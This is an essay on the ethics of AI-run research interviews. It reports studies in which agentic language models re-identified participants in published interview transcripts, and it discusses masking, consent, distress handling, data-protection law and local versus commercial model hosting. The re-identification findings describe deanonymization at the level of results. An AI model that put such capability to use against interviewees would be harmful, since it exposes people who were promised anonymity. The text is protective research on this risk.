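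Anthropic published the transcripts of its first 1,250 interviews with the participants' consent. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Of the 24 that mentioned published work, Li linked six to specific publications, some of them theses with a single author. In several cases, the project was recognisable because of details the scientist gave in answer to the interviewer's follow-up questions.

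Li contacted Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the dataset and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions a courtesy rather than a safeguard. But in the general workforce interviews, the interviewer had assured people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". A participant could easily take that as a promise of anonymity, whatever the consent form said.

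Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%). To measure the risk when the person's identity is known, they also wrote 822 artificial transcripts based on real people with public profiles. In a sample of the transcripts that models could identify, at least one model could still identify 85.3% after names and similar details were masked. These people had publicised themselves online, so most respondents should be harder to find.

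Replacing true details with false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but the false details may ruin the data. If a researcher turns the night guard into a ticket inspector, the reason for opposing the cameras no longer makes sense. For contested topics, it is usually safer to publish the coded reasons and short, checked quotations, and to let other researchers read full transcripts only under an agreement.

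### Consent and distress

For the larger study, Anthropic told participants beforehand that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. It removed identifying information before a small team analysed the answers, and staff checked the selected quotations again by hand.

The terms allow Anthropic to analyze interviews, store them for up to five years and use them to improve its models. Its supplementary privacy policy for research studies covers model training and allows it to share responses with outside researchers or journalists. For sessions since late March 2026, Anthropic may also combine interviews with summaries of how people use Claude, though publication and sharing depend on the choices people make during the session.

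In the December interviews, the interviewer could draw on a user's earlier conversations if the user had switched on Claude's memory feature. This matters for the results as well as for privacy, because some respondents talked to an interviewer that might already have information about their job or their divorce, while others talked to one that had none.

Researchers writing a consent form also can't predict where a conversation will go. Anthropic's interviewer asked about AI, and a Ukrainian soldier answered with an account of dead people lying nearby. A question about immigration can just as easily lead someone to describe a deportation or an assault. Anthropic notes that a text-only interviewer can't hear tone of voice or see a face, so it may miss distress that a person would notice.

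Geiecke and Jaravel's system ends the chat when a participant shows signs of depression. This is better than continuing with the next question, but someone who has just confided something painful may feel rejected. Researchers could instead have the interviewer drop the topic, ask whether the person wants to go on, and give them contact details for a named person on the team. Someone then has to be available to answer, which limits how many interviews a small team can responsibly run in one night.

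### A company's servers or the researchers' own

European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, so a study of contested questions can rarely treat its transcripts as ordinary data. The law still applies after researchers remove names if someone could reasonably identify the participant. The re-identification results make identification harder to rule out for long transcripts.

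Guven and colleagues point out that researchers who send interviews to a commercial model need a formal data processing agreement with the provider and assurances that the provider complies with the law. They consider this difficult to guarantee with large companies. They ran a local model, so no outside company saw the answers. Geiecke and Jaravel's platform can also use a local model after some code changes, but researchers then need much more computing power of their own.

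Running a model locally doesn't prevent re-identification if the researchers later publish the transcripts, and a badly secured university server may be less safe than a company's. Local models can also be weaker interviewers. For a study of whether a town should install cameras, a commercial model with a proper contract may be a reasonable choice. For interviews with undocumented immigrants, who could be deported if a transcript leaked, a local model is easier to defend even if it interviews somewhat less well.

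Where the transcript goes may also affect what people say. To test this, researchers could offer everyone an interview with the same locally hosted model. They would tell a random half that the transcript will stay at the university and the other half, truthfully, that it will also go to an AI company for analysis. If people in the first group are more likely to take part or to admit unpopular views, local hosting improves the data as well as protecting it.
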